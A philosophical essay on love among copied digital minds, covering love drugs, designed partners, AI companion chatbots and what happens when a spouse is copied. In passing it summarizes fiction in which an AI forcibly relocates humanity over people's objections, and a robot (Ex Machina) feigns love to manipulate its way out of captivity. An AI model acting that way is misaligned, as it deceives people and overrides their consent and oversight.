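They would probably agree about friendship as well. Prinzing lists four kinds of love that psychologists distinguish: romantic love, attachment, the companionate love between friends and family, and compassionate love for someone in need. He reports that people across several cultures consider trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect central to love, and find it contradictory to say that someone loves a person without caring about that person's good. Dora has all of this in her friendships, and would object as strongly as Clara if an engineer offered to remove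 it. Both women would therefore reject a future in which nobody cared about anyone, but only Clara would reject one without romance.

Beyond this, the answer depends on the method of idealizing. If it gives Dora back the feelings she needs to appreciate love, she may well want love, and a world of Doras is missing something by its own standards. If it leaves her feelings alone, that world isn't missing anything by those standards. Bykvist's test could favor either woman. Nor does any of these theories of well-being offer an easy way to decide whether to make the next million copies from Clara or from Dora. Each copy of Clara would probably be glad to be able to love, and each copy of Dora would probably be glad to be free of it, so whoever chooses between them needs a further view about which kind of gladness is worth more.

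## Whether induced love and designed partners would be enough

Dora had engineers remove her capacity for love. Clara could ask them for something less drastic, such as a way to turn sexual desire on and off, help in staying attached to one person, a broader taste in partners, or a partner made to suit her. If ordinary love became rare among copied minds, one of these might be the closest thing they had to it.

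*The Technological Future of Love* (Nyholm, Danaher and Earp, 2021) describes three worries about technologies of this kind. Apps that track a relationship may lead a couple to care about things they can count, such as messages and gifts, and neglect tenderness. Love drugs may lead people to see love mainly as a means to good health. Artificial companions may lead people to care about how a lover behaves and forget about what the lover feels. Hanson's emulations might make the first mistake when they looked up how earlier copies of themselves had got on with somebody's clan, because the records could show how long each couple stayed together but little about what the relationship was like.

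The three philosophers disagree about how serious some of these worries are, but they share what they call "cautious optimism". They think a risk is usually a reason to improve or regulate a technology, and would ban one only as a last resort. They would judge each technology by values such as autonomy as well as by present ideas about love. People now tend to think lovers should suit each other, be irreplaceable to each other and stay together through bad times. A technology might weaken one of these ideals and still help people who have suffered in love or never found it.

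### A switch for desire

A switch for sexual desire changes the least. Clara would meet people in the usual way, and when the switch was on she would feel the same desire as before. Her partner might still mind, because part of the pleasure of being wanted is that the other person didn't decide to want you. A husband who knew about the switch might wonder whether her desire had anything to do with him.

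Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu defend this kind of control in *Love Drugs* (2020). Many people love being overwhelmed by romantic feeling and are devastated when it fades. They may blame their partner and rush into a divorce, although nothing was wrong except their idea of love. Earp and Savulescu suggest that loving may be partly an art, which takes effort and some knowledge of how love works, including its chemistry. A wife who turned her desire back on because she missed wanting her husband would hardly be indifferent to him.

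Extending the switch to boredom would be riskier. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky recalls a friend who wanted to spend a million years having sex with artificial partners. When Yudkowsky told him he would get bored, the friend answered that he would modify his brain to prevent it. Two years later the friend had changed his mind, without having met an artificial partner. Boredom is one way people find out that a relationship lacks something, so an emulation who had edited it out might never find out.

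### Cupid's arrow

Savulescu and Anders Sandberg started the philosophical debate about love drugs with *Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage* (2008). They argued that lasting relationships make people happier, healthier and longer-lived, and that research on bonding suggests drugs could strengthen them. Meadow voles, for example, don't normally form pairs, but they began to behave like prairie voles, which do, when researchers gave them the prairie vole's vasopressin receptors. Savulescu and Sandberg discussed using drugs to start relationships as well as to repair them, and admitted that both ideas were controversial. Earp and Savulescu's later book is more moderate, and proposes adding drugs such as MDMA to couples therapy.

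Such a drug may not exist yet. *The evidence for the pharmaceutical strengthening of attachment* asks whether the experiments with oxytocin strengthened attachment itself or only something related to it. An oxytocin nasal spray might make a husband more attentive for an evening without making him more attached to his wife.

Suppose a drug did work. In his paper *Love Troubles* (2015), Sven Nyholm considers two things you might learn about your partner. You might believe they love you unaided and learn that they have needed a drug all along, or believe they need the drug and learn that they have never taken it. Nyholm expects most people to be disappointed by the first discovery and to welcome the second, which suggests that they want something the drug can't provide.

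Nyholm (2024) argues in *More love troubles* that people who want love for its own sake want an attachment that lasts through changes such as a new job or haircut. It should come from a disposition in the lover, brought out by who the beloved is rather than by a drug. Nyholm also thinks a love that would end without the drug is brittle.

The philosopher Emma Gordon replied in *Human Enhancement and Well-Being* (2023) that this confuses what causes love with what love consists in. Winning a football match consists in scoring more goals, even if a good breakfast helped the players score them. In the same way, a man can love his wife for who she is even if a drug helped him to do so. Nyholm answers with a story in which Cupid shoots A with an arrow as A walks past B, and A at once begins to sincerely value B for B's own sake. B would probably still prefer that A had got to know B first. Nyholm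 concludes that we want to be the cause of another person's love, as well as to be valued in the right way.

Nyholm is right about Cupid, but ordinary love also has causes that have nothing to do with who the beloved is. Nobody chooses their brain chemistry, and music, dancing, a good night's sleep and living nearby all help people fall in love. The sociologist James Bossard examined 5,000 Philadelphia marriage licenses and found that about a third of the couples had lived within five blocks of each other (*Residential Propinquity as a Factor in Marriage Selection*, 1932). If causes like these made love worthless, no love would be worthwhile.

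*Love and Cause* (2026) distinguishes cases more usefully, by whether the beloved's identity still plays the right part in causing the love rather than by whether anyone used an enhancement. Enhanced love can be worth having even if unenhanced love would be better. Nyholm and Gordon are closer to this position than their dispute suggests, since both think love becomes less desirable as the drug plays a larger part in causing it.

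Emulations could find out how much of the work an edit does. Suppose Clara is fond of a man called Ben and is considering an edit that would help her become attached to him. Engineers could give the edit to two of her copies and have one spend a month with Ben and the other with a stranger. If both fell equally in love, the edit would be Cupid's arrow. If only the copy with Ben did, the edit may have just removed an obstacle, such as the fear left over from Clara's last breakup. (An unedited pair of copies might give embarrassing results too.)

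Ngo's short story *The Gentle Romance* gives an example of help that only removes obstacles. A lonely man has an AI model of his own mind, which prompts him to ask out Elena, a woman he meets at a writing event. After their first date, it helps him trace his unease to a girl who called him a creep at school and a woman who stood him up. The model doesn't create his attraction to Elena, since he had already been unable to take his eyes off her when she read her story aloud.

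An edit might also work too well, which would be a worse problem than brittleness. A permanent change to Clara's file, unlike a course of pills, needs no further doses, so she could stay attached to Ben even if he became cruel. She would then need a second edit to leave him, and might not want one. Whoever controlled such edits would also have great power over her. An employer could make her devoted to a teammate so that neither asked for a transfer. Gordon proposes that people consult a trained counselor before they enhance themselves, which would help a couple who wanted the edit but not a worker whose employer had ordered it.

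### A wider taste

In Ted Chiang's story *Liking What You See* (2002), people can have a procedure that stops them from seeing differences in beauty between faces. Some philosophers have since defended the idea of "attraction-expanding technology", a drug or device that would reduce or remove the influence of physical appearance on whom a person is attracted to. Unlike a love drug, it would not tie anyone to a particular partner. Its users would have more people to choose from and could look for someone whose character suited them.

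The benefit would depend on how many people used it. Suppose Clara meets 1,000 single men, is attracted to 10% of them, and independently attracts 10% of them. On average, she and 10 of the men are attracted to each other. If one man in 50 has a character that suits her, there is only about an 18% chance that any of those 10 does. If she broadens her taste to half of the men, the number of mutual attractions rises to about 50, and she can expect one good match. If the men also broaden their tastes to the same extent, it rises to about 250, and she can expect five. Someone who had attracted only 1% of people would gain far more from the change in others' tastes, and might also face less prejudice at work.

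More choice could make people less willing to settle down. Defenders reply that anyone who wants fewer options can limit them by a more sensible criterion than looks, for example by dating only people who live nearby. They also expect some users to become attracted to a sex that did not attract them before, and see nothing wrong with that if it harms nobody. A more serious danger is that the same research could help people who want to eliminate same-sex desire.

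This technology does well by Nyholm's standard, since most people would rather be loved for their character than for their looks. Clara might be less flattered by a man's attraction if he was attracted to half the people he met, but attraction would only get them talking, and what happened next would depend on her.

The case is weaker for emulations, because their appearance would be designed anyway. To widen their choice of partners much further, engineers would have to change how emulations respond to voices, manners and jokes, which are closer than appearance to who a person is. A man edited to find everyone funny would no longer be responding to Clara's sense of humor.

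### A partner made to order

Yudkowsky wrote a short story to accompany *Interpersonal Entanglement* that shows what might be wrong with giving people ideal partners. Stephen Grass, who is happily married, wakes up in a cell on Mars with the most beautiful woman he has ever seen, who is conscious and was created five minutes earlier. An artificial intelligence has been trying to make people happy. One of its programmer's 107 precautions forbids it to alter human minds, and it has concluded that men and women as they are can never make each other happiest. It has therefore sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else, and created partners for both. It knows that they object, but the programmer chose not to let objections stop it, because people can be wrong about what will make them happy. Almost 90% of humanity asks it to die within minutes.

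Much of the horror comes from the kidnapping and what happens to Grass's marriage. Some readers thought the arrangement sounded rather pleasant. To judge the partner separately from the crime, we can imagine that Ben is single and lonely and asks a company to make him a partner. The company scans a willing woman, edits a copy until she is bound to adore him, and introduces them.

Ben would have a real person who really loved him, and she would indirectly love him for who he was, since the engineers worked from a description of him. But she would have loved him before they had spoken. In Nyholm's terms, their time together would have had no part in causing her love.

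The designed partner has more to complain about than Ben does, because her tastes were shaped so that a customer could have her. The usual defense is that nobody chooses what they find lovable. Clara didn't pick the genes and upbringing that gave her her tastes, but nobody shaped them for a customer. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) that designers of conscious machines should give them a proper sense of their own worth and the freedom to explore other values. A partner who had both might decide to leave Ben, and a guarantee that she wouldn't may be what he was paying for.

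Without that freedom, Ben would have trouble knowing whether his partner loved him. Affection from someone who can't leave is poor evidence of love, because a captive has good reason to pretend. Nyholm and colleagues discuss the film *Ex Machina* (2014), in which an imprisoned robot called Ava manipulates a young programmer into believing she has feelings for him so that she can escape. If engineers made pretending impossible, Ben could be sure that his partner was sincere, but she would still have had no opportunity to turn him down.

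Yudkowsky would rather adjust men and women slightly, because this would preserve what is interesting about loving someone who wasn't tailored to you. A commenter on *Interpersonal Entanglement* replied that a designed partner needn't be simple or easy. The world's best chess player might find a computer a more interesting opponent than any human, and someone who understood what was good for them might order a partner who was just as challenging. This answers the charge of simplicity well, but someone who orders a partner who will disagree with them has probably decided in advance how much disagreement they will tolerate.

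### A partner who feels nothing

*Interpersonal Entanglement* begins with a chat room remark that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls", by which Yudkowsky means romantic partners without consciousness, would probably be a vast improvement for most of humanity. He thinks anyone whose grand vision of the future is less fun than that should choose the lair. But he objects to the catgirls because they would make romance a single-player game. He imagines men and women retreating to their ideal artificial partners, perhaps on opposite sides of the galaxy, and finds it sad.

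Nozick's experience machine supports him. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things and not just seem to do them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with something beyond what other people have made. A man in the machine believes that his wife loves him even though nobody does.

People may also refuse because they are attached to the lives they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story and asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. The groups were small, but the answers suggest that contact with reality is one of several things people want. If they didn't care about it at all, it would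 be odd for about half of the first group to give up everyone they knew for it.

Two emulations who have dinner in a virtual restaurant are in contact with each other as fully as any human couple. They spend much of their lives in virtual reality, so they have little reason to object that the restaurant isn't real. But an emulation who has dinner there with only a simulation of a lover isn't in contact with anyone.

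Some people already have partners of this kind, or believe they do. In "My Boyfriend is AI" (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues used automated classifiers to study 1,506 of the most popular posts in an online community with more than 27,000 members. Some members had exchanged rings with their chatbots. About 10% of the posts described a relationship that began while the person was using the chatbot for something else, and 6.5% described someone who had deliberately looked for an AI companion. In about a quarter of the posts, people said the relationship had improved their lives overall, and in about 3% they said it had done harm. Nearly 10% mentioned emotional dependence. Some people grieved when an update changed their partner's personality. People who had tried a chatbot and been disappointed would be unlikely to post there.

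*Counterfeit Connections* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), a national survey of about 3,000 American adults, found that 19% had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. About a fifth of these users preferred talking to an AI over talking to a real person. Users were also more likely to be depressed, though depression may lead people to chatbots as easily as chatbots lead people to depression.

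So a partner that may feel nothing can satisfy at least part of the wish for a bond, for some people and for a while. But being satisfied with a bond doesn't show how much it is worth. A man whose wife despises him but hides it perfectly may be satisfied all his life, and few people would want to be him. Still, someone who would otherwise have nobody may be much better off with a chatbot.

John Danaher, one of the three philosophers, has defended robot companions by arguing that we never observe anyone's feelings directly. We judge them by behavior, so a robot that consistently behaved like a loving partner would give us the same reason to believe in its love that we have with a human partner. But companies train chatbots on human writing, much of it about love, so a chatbot would produce loving words whether or not it felt anything. An emulation's loving words would be better evidence, because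 they would come from a working copy of the brain processes that produce them in humans. If some chatbots turned out to have experiences, they would count as made-to-order partners, and users would have to ask whether the chatbots had ever been free to refuse.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for an engineered relationship. Nozick's tank and Yudkowsky's catgirls show why the partner should have experiences. Ava and the woman made for Ben show why the partner should be free to refuse or leave. Cupid's arrow shows why love should respond to a particular person. Yudkowsky's preference for partners who aren't tailored to each other suggests that a partner should also be able to change the lover in ways the lover didn't request.

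| Form | Does the partner have experiences? | Can the partner refuse or leave? | Does the love respond to this person? | Can the partner change the lover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire with a switch | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it is on | Yes |
| Attachment induced or strengthened | Yes | Yes, but the edited lover may be unable to | Only if the edit removes an obstacle | Yes |
| Attraction widened by design | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it extends to everything about a person | Yes |
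| Conscious partner made to fit | Yes | Only if the designers allowed it | Yes, but from a description | Less, the closer the fit |
| Simulated partner with no experience | No | No, though a company can withdraw it | In what it says, but it feels nothing | Yes, but with no concern for the lover |

Widened attraction does best, and a switch for desire comes close. Both leave two people to find each other and work out the rest of their relationship. Results vary most for induced attachment, because the same edit could help a frightened person love Ben or make her unable to leave him.

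A simulated partner can't pass the test of experience, no matter how much engineers improve its behavior. The posts about dependence show that it changes people, but it loses nothing when they change for the worse. People could still enjoy it, but their love would not count as returned under any of the four philosophical theories of love.

More change is not always better, either. In Ngo's story, the man and Elena upload their minds and share more and more of their thoughts, until they hold a second wedding and merge into one. After that, neither can refuse the other anything, because they are no longer separate people.

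The made-to-order partner could improve most. Suppose the company that made a partner for Ben left her free to leave and told her so. If she stayed through ten years of arguments in which each sometimes changed the other's mind, she would pass all four tests. The way they met would still be disturbing, but they would no longer be together because of it.

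## Whether love holds when the beloved can be copied

Copying could change love even if nobody edited anyone's feelings or designed a partner. Suppose two emulations, Ana and Ben, married ten years ago. One night an employer saves Ben's state and starts a thousand copies on new machines, while the original Ben keeps running on his old one. In the morning 1,001 men remember marrying Ana, and each expects to have dinner with her.

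The philosopher Amihud Gilead argues in *We Are Not Replicable* (2014) that nobody could really copy a person, because each person is singular. If he is right, the attempted copies of Ben are strangers who seem to remember his life. But they would still miss Ana, and she would still have to decide what she felt about them.

### Loving a type

"Are Persons Bodies?", an essay in Bernard Williams's *Problems of the Self* (1973), considers a machine that could record the information in a brain and print several people from it. Williams treats the person as a type and each printed copy as a token, just as a novel is a type and its physical copies are tokens. A room with two copies of Mary Smith and three of Tom Robinson contains five people if we count tokens and two if we count types.

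If people could be copied, someone could love Mary Smith the type rather than one particular copy. Williams compares this to loving an opera. A person who badly wants to hear *Figaro* will go to a poor provincial performance if there is no other, and the lover would likewise visit a run-down Mary Smith who lived nearby. If Ana loved her husband Ben in this way, she could have dinner with a copy of him from the next office when he had to work late. Williams thinks much of what we call love "would begin to crack" under such conditions. He suggests that describing love for a person as basically love for a body is grotesquely misleading but not a deep mistake.

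If Williams is right about bodies, love for an emulation like Ben is a problem even before he is copied, because emulations have no ordinary bodies. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, answers Williams by describing a community in which everyone over 30 enters a machine once a year. The machine destroys the person's body and builds a youthful replica with the same mind, and nobody makes two replicas at once. Parfit says that if he loved Mary Smith, he ought to love her replica. An identical twin could not take her place, because the twin would have no memory of their life together, but the replica would remember all of it. He thinks that a lover who refused to love the replica would have to believe that identity involves a deep fact beyond body and mind, which Parfit denies, or think replication nearly as bad as death, or have stopped loving for no reason. He doubts that anyone loves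 a particular body, since even a purely physical obsession is with a kind of body and could move to the twin.

Emulations would always live in something like Parfit's community, because they change machines whenever they change speed. Ana's husband may have been replaced by a replica dozens of times without her noticing.

Parfit agrees with Williams about the case where many replicas exist at once. He imagines fifty replicas of Greta Garbo at the age of 30 and says that loving the type would be very different from ordinary love. It could not be mutual, because a type, like the number nine, cannot love anybody. Each of the fifty Garbos might love him back, but if he and one of them came to love each other, their shared history would lead him away from loving the type. Both philosophers think the danger to love comes from several copies existing together, though only Williams thinks we need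 bodies to avoid it.

### Why not any Ben?

Suppose Ana loves Ben because he is kind and makes her laugh. Every copy of Ben is equally kind and funny, so any of them should do as well, and a copy altered so that he doesn't snore should do better. If she doesn't love him for his qualities, it is hard to say what she does love. Pascal concluded that we love only qualities, never people, because smallpox can end a man's love for a beautiful woman without killing her. *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004), by the philosopher Christopher Grau, replies with a thought experiment. A close friend is about to leave for a distant planet, and an exact duplicate will take over her life here. Most people would feel a loss. If you were leaving instead, and your friend didn't mind having your duplicate in your place, you might wonder whether she had ever cared about you.

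In *Love and History*, Grau (2010) explains the loss by distinguishing what starts love from what it is directed at. He develops the philosopher Robert Kraut's analogy between love and proper names. A description may help us attach a name to someone, but the name then belongs to that person and not to anyone else who fits the description. Similarly, Ana may have fallen for Ben's jokes, but she now loves the man with whom she has an actual past. Parfit thinks the past matters because of the memories it leaves, whereas Grau thinks the past itself matters and that a duplicate has only a simulated one. Grau considers this way of loving as basic as caring about one's own survival, which also needs no further reason, and he doesn't try to prove that people ought to love like this.

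Grau's account doesn't clearly rule out any of the 1,001 Bens. It seems to imply that Ana should go home with the Ben on the old machine, but he moved there only last week, to run faster, and the machines on which he courted and married her may have been scrapped. If he kept his connection to the marriage when he moved to a new machine, it is hard to see why the copies should lack it because they started on one. Grau himself notes that when one person divides into two, both share the same past. The account does clearly rule out a man whom a company had built from Ana's diary to resemble Ben, however perfect the resemblance, because nothing that happened to Ben produced him.

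One might still insist that only the Ben on the old machine "was there". Milligan makes this point in *The Duplication of Love's Reasons* (2013) about Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which an alien ocean produces a duplicate of a man's dead wife, Rheya. Milligan thinks the husband has some reasons to love both women, such as their gentleness and sense of humor. He has other reasons to love only his wife, because she stayed with him when he was weak and came to love him by her own choice. He also has reasons to love only the duplicate, such as her strange and vulnerable position. Milligan says that if the husband loves the duplicate, it is a new love.

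Ben's copies have a better claim than Lem's duplicate. In the 2002 film of the story, which Grau discusses in *Love, Loss, and Identity in Solaris*, the duplicate complains that she remembers things but doesn't remember being there. Ben's copies would remember being there, because their memories come from his file and not from Ana's recollections. They love Ana only because an earlier Ben chose to, but the love any husband wakes up with also comes from his earlier self.

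Shared history explains why Ana should prefer a Ben to a stranger with his virtues, but not which Ben she should prefer. Erich Matthes (2013) similarly argues in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* that heirlooms and artifacts are valuable because they connect us with the past, whether or not they are irreplaceable. Each Ben connects Ana with the same ten years, so none of them is her only connection to that past.

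### A thousand husbands

Kolodny's theory is that loving someone involves valuing a relationship with them, so the result for Ana depends on which Bens share in the marriage. If they all do, she has 1,001 relationships with the same first ten years, and equal reason to love each man. If only the Ben on the old machine does, the others love her because of a relationship they never had. They would be like a man who had dreamed that he was married, except that the events they remember really happened. The first result seems much more plausible.

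On Velleman's theory, Ana sees Ben's worth as a person through his looks and manner, which all the copies share, so she might find herself equally defenseless with each of them. But that worth can't be exchanged for anything else. If one Ben died, the survivors would not make up for him, just as a parent who lost one identical twin would not think the other made up for the loss. Ana could therefore have the same reason to love every Ben and still have no reason to treat them as interchangeable, though the theory doesn't settle which of them she should spend time with.

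None of this gives the Bens reason to doubt their love, because there is still only one Ana and each of them remembers why he loves her. But they lack her company. If she spent one evening with each Ben in turn, he would see her about once every two years and nine months.

### After a year

The copies are exactly alike only at the start. One goes to work on tax returns, another looks after a difficult client, and a third hears that Ana isn't coming and stops telling jokes. Williams says that copied people become blurred copies of the original but also increasingly individual, and that a lover might welcome this. He could love a woman despite her being a Mary Smith, and as she grew less like the other Mary Smiths, he would feel surer of what he loved about her.

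Suppose Ben is copied after ten years with Ana, and she takes one of the Bens home. After a year, about 9% of their history together is history that no other Ben shares, and after ten years half of it is. These percentages understate the change if she fell ill during the first year and he nursed her. By then another Ben would be a poor substitute, although he would have done the same in her husband's place.

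That last point may bother her, because people like to think that what a partner does for them shows something special about that partner, and Ana has good evidence that a thousand other men would have done it too. She might also learn less flattering things about him. If 200 of the copies became bullies when an employer put them in charge of others, she would know something about her husband that no human wife could find out. That would be a reason for him not to manage people, but hardly a reason for her to leave him, since he hasn't bullied anyone.

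### Promises and jealousy

When they married, Ana and Ben promised to be faithful and to live together. All 1,001 Bens remember making these promises, and all of them could stay faithful, though it would be cruel to expect a thousand men to give up other women for a wife who lived with someone else. Ana could release them, but her own promise is harder to deal with, because every Ben remembers receiving it and she can't live with only one of them and also keep her word to the rest.

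Ben's wife could say she made her promise to Ben as a type, not to one individual, so an affair with a copy of him would not be infidelity. The husband who spent that evening alone would probably disagree, because he is an individual and can be lonely.

Ana and Ben would do better to agree on a rule before either of them is copied. They might decide that the marriage continues with whoever is still on the old machine, or they might draw lots. Being on the old machine is a weak reason for Ana to love one Ben more than another, but it makes a good tiebreaker because the rule only has to be clear and settled in advance, like a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

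Consent given in advance might not prevent much jealousy. Before he is copied, Ben can cheerfully agree that one copy should go home to Ana, because he expects some Ben to be happy. Afterwards, a thousand copies find that the one going home is someone else. Jealous people often tell themselves that a rival is richer or better looking, but these copies could not, because the one who goes home has nothing they lack except Ana. Hanson's social circles, with one member of each clan, would at least keep the others from meeting him socially.

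### Copying the couple

Hanson expects employers to copy whole work teams together, and they could do the same with couples. If a firm made a thousand copies each of Ana and Ben, every new Ben would wake up beside a new Ana. Nobody would lose a spouse, and each copy could treat their vows as applying to the partner they woke up with.

If a couple, Ana and Ben, were copied together several times and each pair woke in its own apartment, an engineer who mixed up the files and put one Ana with the Ben from next door would do no harm at first, because she has exactly the same past with both Bens. After a few years, the same mistake would be a disaster. Everything before the copying belongs equally to all the couples, so each partner has become irreplaceable through their life together since then.

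Suppose one of the Anas loses her Ben in a hardware failure. If he had saved a copy of himself the night before, she could run it and have a husband who had forgotten a day. That is close to Parfit's community, and few people would call her a widow. If the latest surviving copy dated from the wedding, that Ben would never have lived with her and would love her as she used to be. She might prefer to marry another Ben who had lost his Ana. He would remember the wedding and the first ten years, and each would be grieving for someone who looked just like the other.

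The thousand couples would also learn a lot from one another. If 300 separated within five years, the rest would know roughly how fragile their own marriage had been when they were copied, and could ask the 300 what had gone wrong.

The main obstacle to copying couples together is money. A firm that needed a thousand Bens might have no work for a thousand Anas, and at wages that barely covered the cost of running one mind, few Bens could support a partner. A couple could refuse to let anyone copy either of them alone, but an employer with other good candidates would hire someone willing to be copied without a partner.

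### A husband for eight hours

If Ben's copies were spurs, made for one day's work, they might not live long enough to need a wife. A spur starts at nine, remembers kissing Ana goodbye, and ends at five. The other Ben goes home with no memory of what the spur did.

Parfit tells a similar story in which he is the one about to die. A scanner sends his replica to Mars but damages his heart, leaving him only a few days to live. The replica tells him by video that he loves Parfit's wife and will look after the children with her. In the story, this consoles Parfit only a little. He argues that it should console him a lot, because the replica has nearly everything worth caring about in survival, and a few days' overlap between their lives hardly matters. He admits that his view is hard to believe in this case, and says that an overlap of forty years would make a real difference.

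Parfit also compares the case to his own experience with sleeping pills that erased his memory of the time just before he fell asleep. If he solved a problem during that time, he had to write himself a letter as if to another person, and he once found one under his razor. Ben's spur could leave a letter too. If Parfit is right, Ana doesn't lose a husband at five o'clock, any more than she would if Ben forgot an afternoon.

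But suppose the spur calls Ana at lunchtime and they finally settle an old quarrel about her sister. By evening, only Ana remembers. She can tell Ben about it, but it will be news to him, and he may not agree with what his spur conceded. The better the conversation was, the more of their shared history the couple loses. A spur can care about Ana as much as Ben does and can help her, for example by finishing the work so that Ben gets home early. But he can't build a life with her, and it might be wise for them not to talk.

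A spur with four hours left could also betray Ana by sleeping with a colleague, and Ben would never remember it. She would have no rival to fear, since the affair would be over for good by evening. She might still mind a great deal, because the man who did it was her husband as he was at nine that morning.

### If the others went away

Williams's argument about identity also helps sort out the features of love. He rejects the proposal that a copy counts as Ben only if no one else has the same memories and character. He objects that we could then turn a man into Ben by getting rid of the others who have them, without changing anything about the man himself.

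If a thousand Bens left for another star a year after the copying and never made contact, Ana could then keep her promise to the only Ben she would ever see again. Her husband would have no copies nearby to make him jealous, and nobody would have to ask which Ben she meant. Exclusivity and promises that only one person can hold do depend on there being only one Ben, or at least on an agreement to treat one of them as the husband.

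Ben's kindness, his worth as a person, his concern for Ana and her desire for him were there all along. Their ten years of marriage were no less real while a thousand other men remembered them. Katalin Farkas (2023) has argued that digital objects are by nature replaceable and people are not. Ben is both a digital object and a person. On the first morning, Ana could have gone home with any of the copies without losing any of the marriage, though the man she left behind would have lost her. A year later, this was no longer true because she and one of the Bens had spent the year together, not because the others had left.
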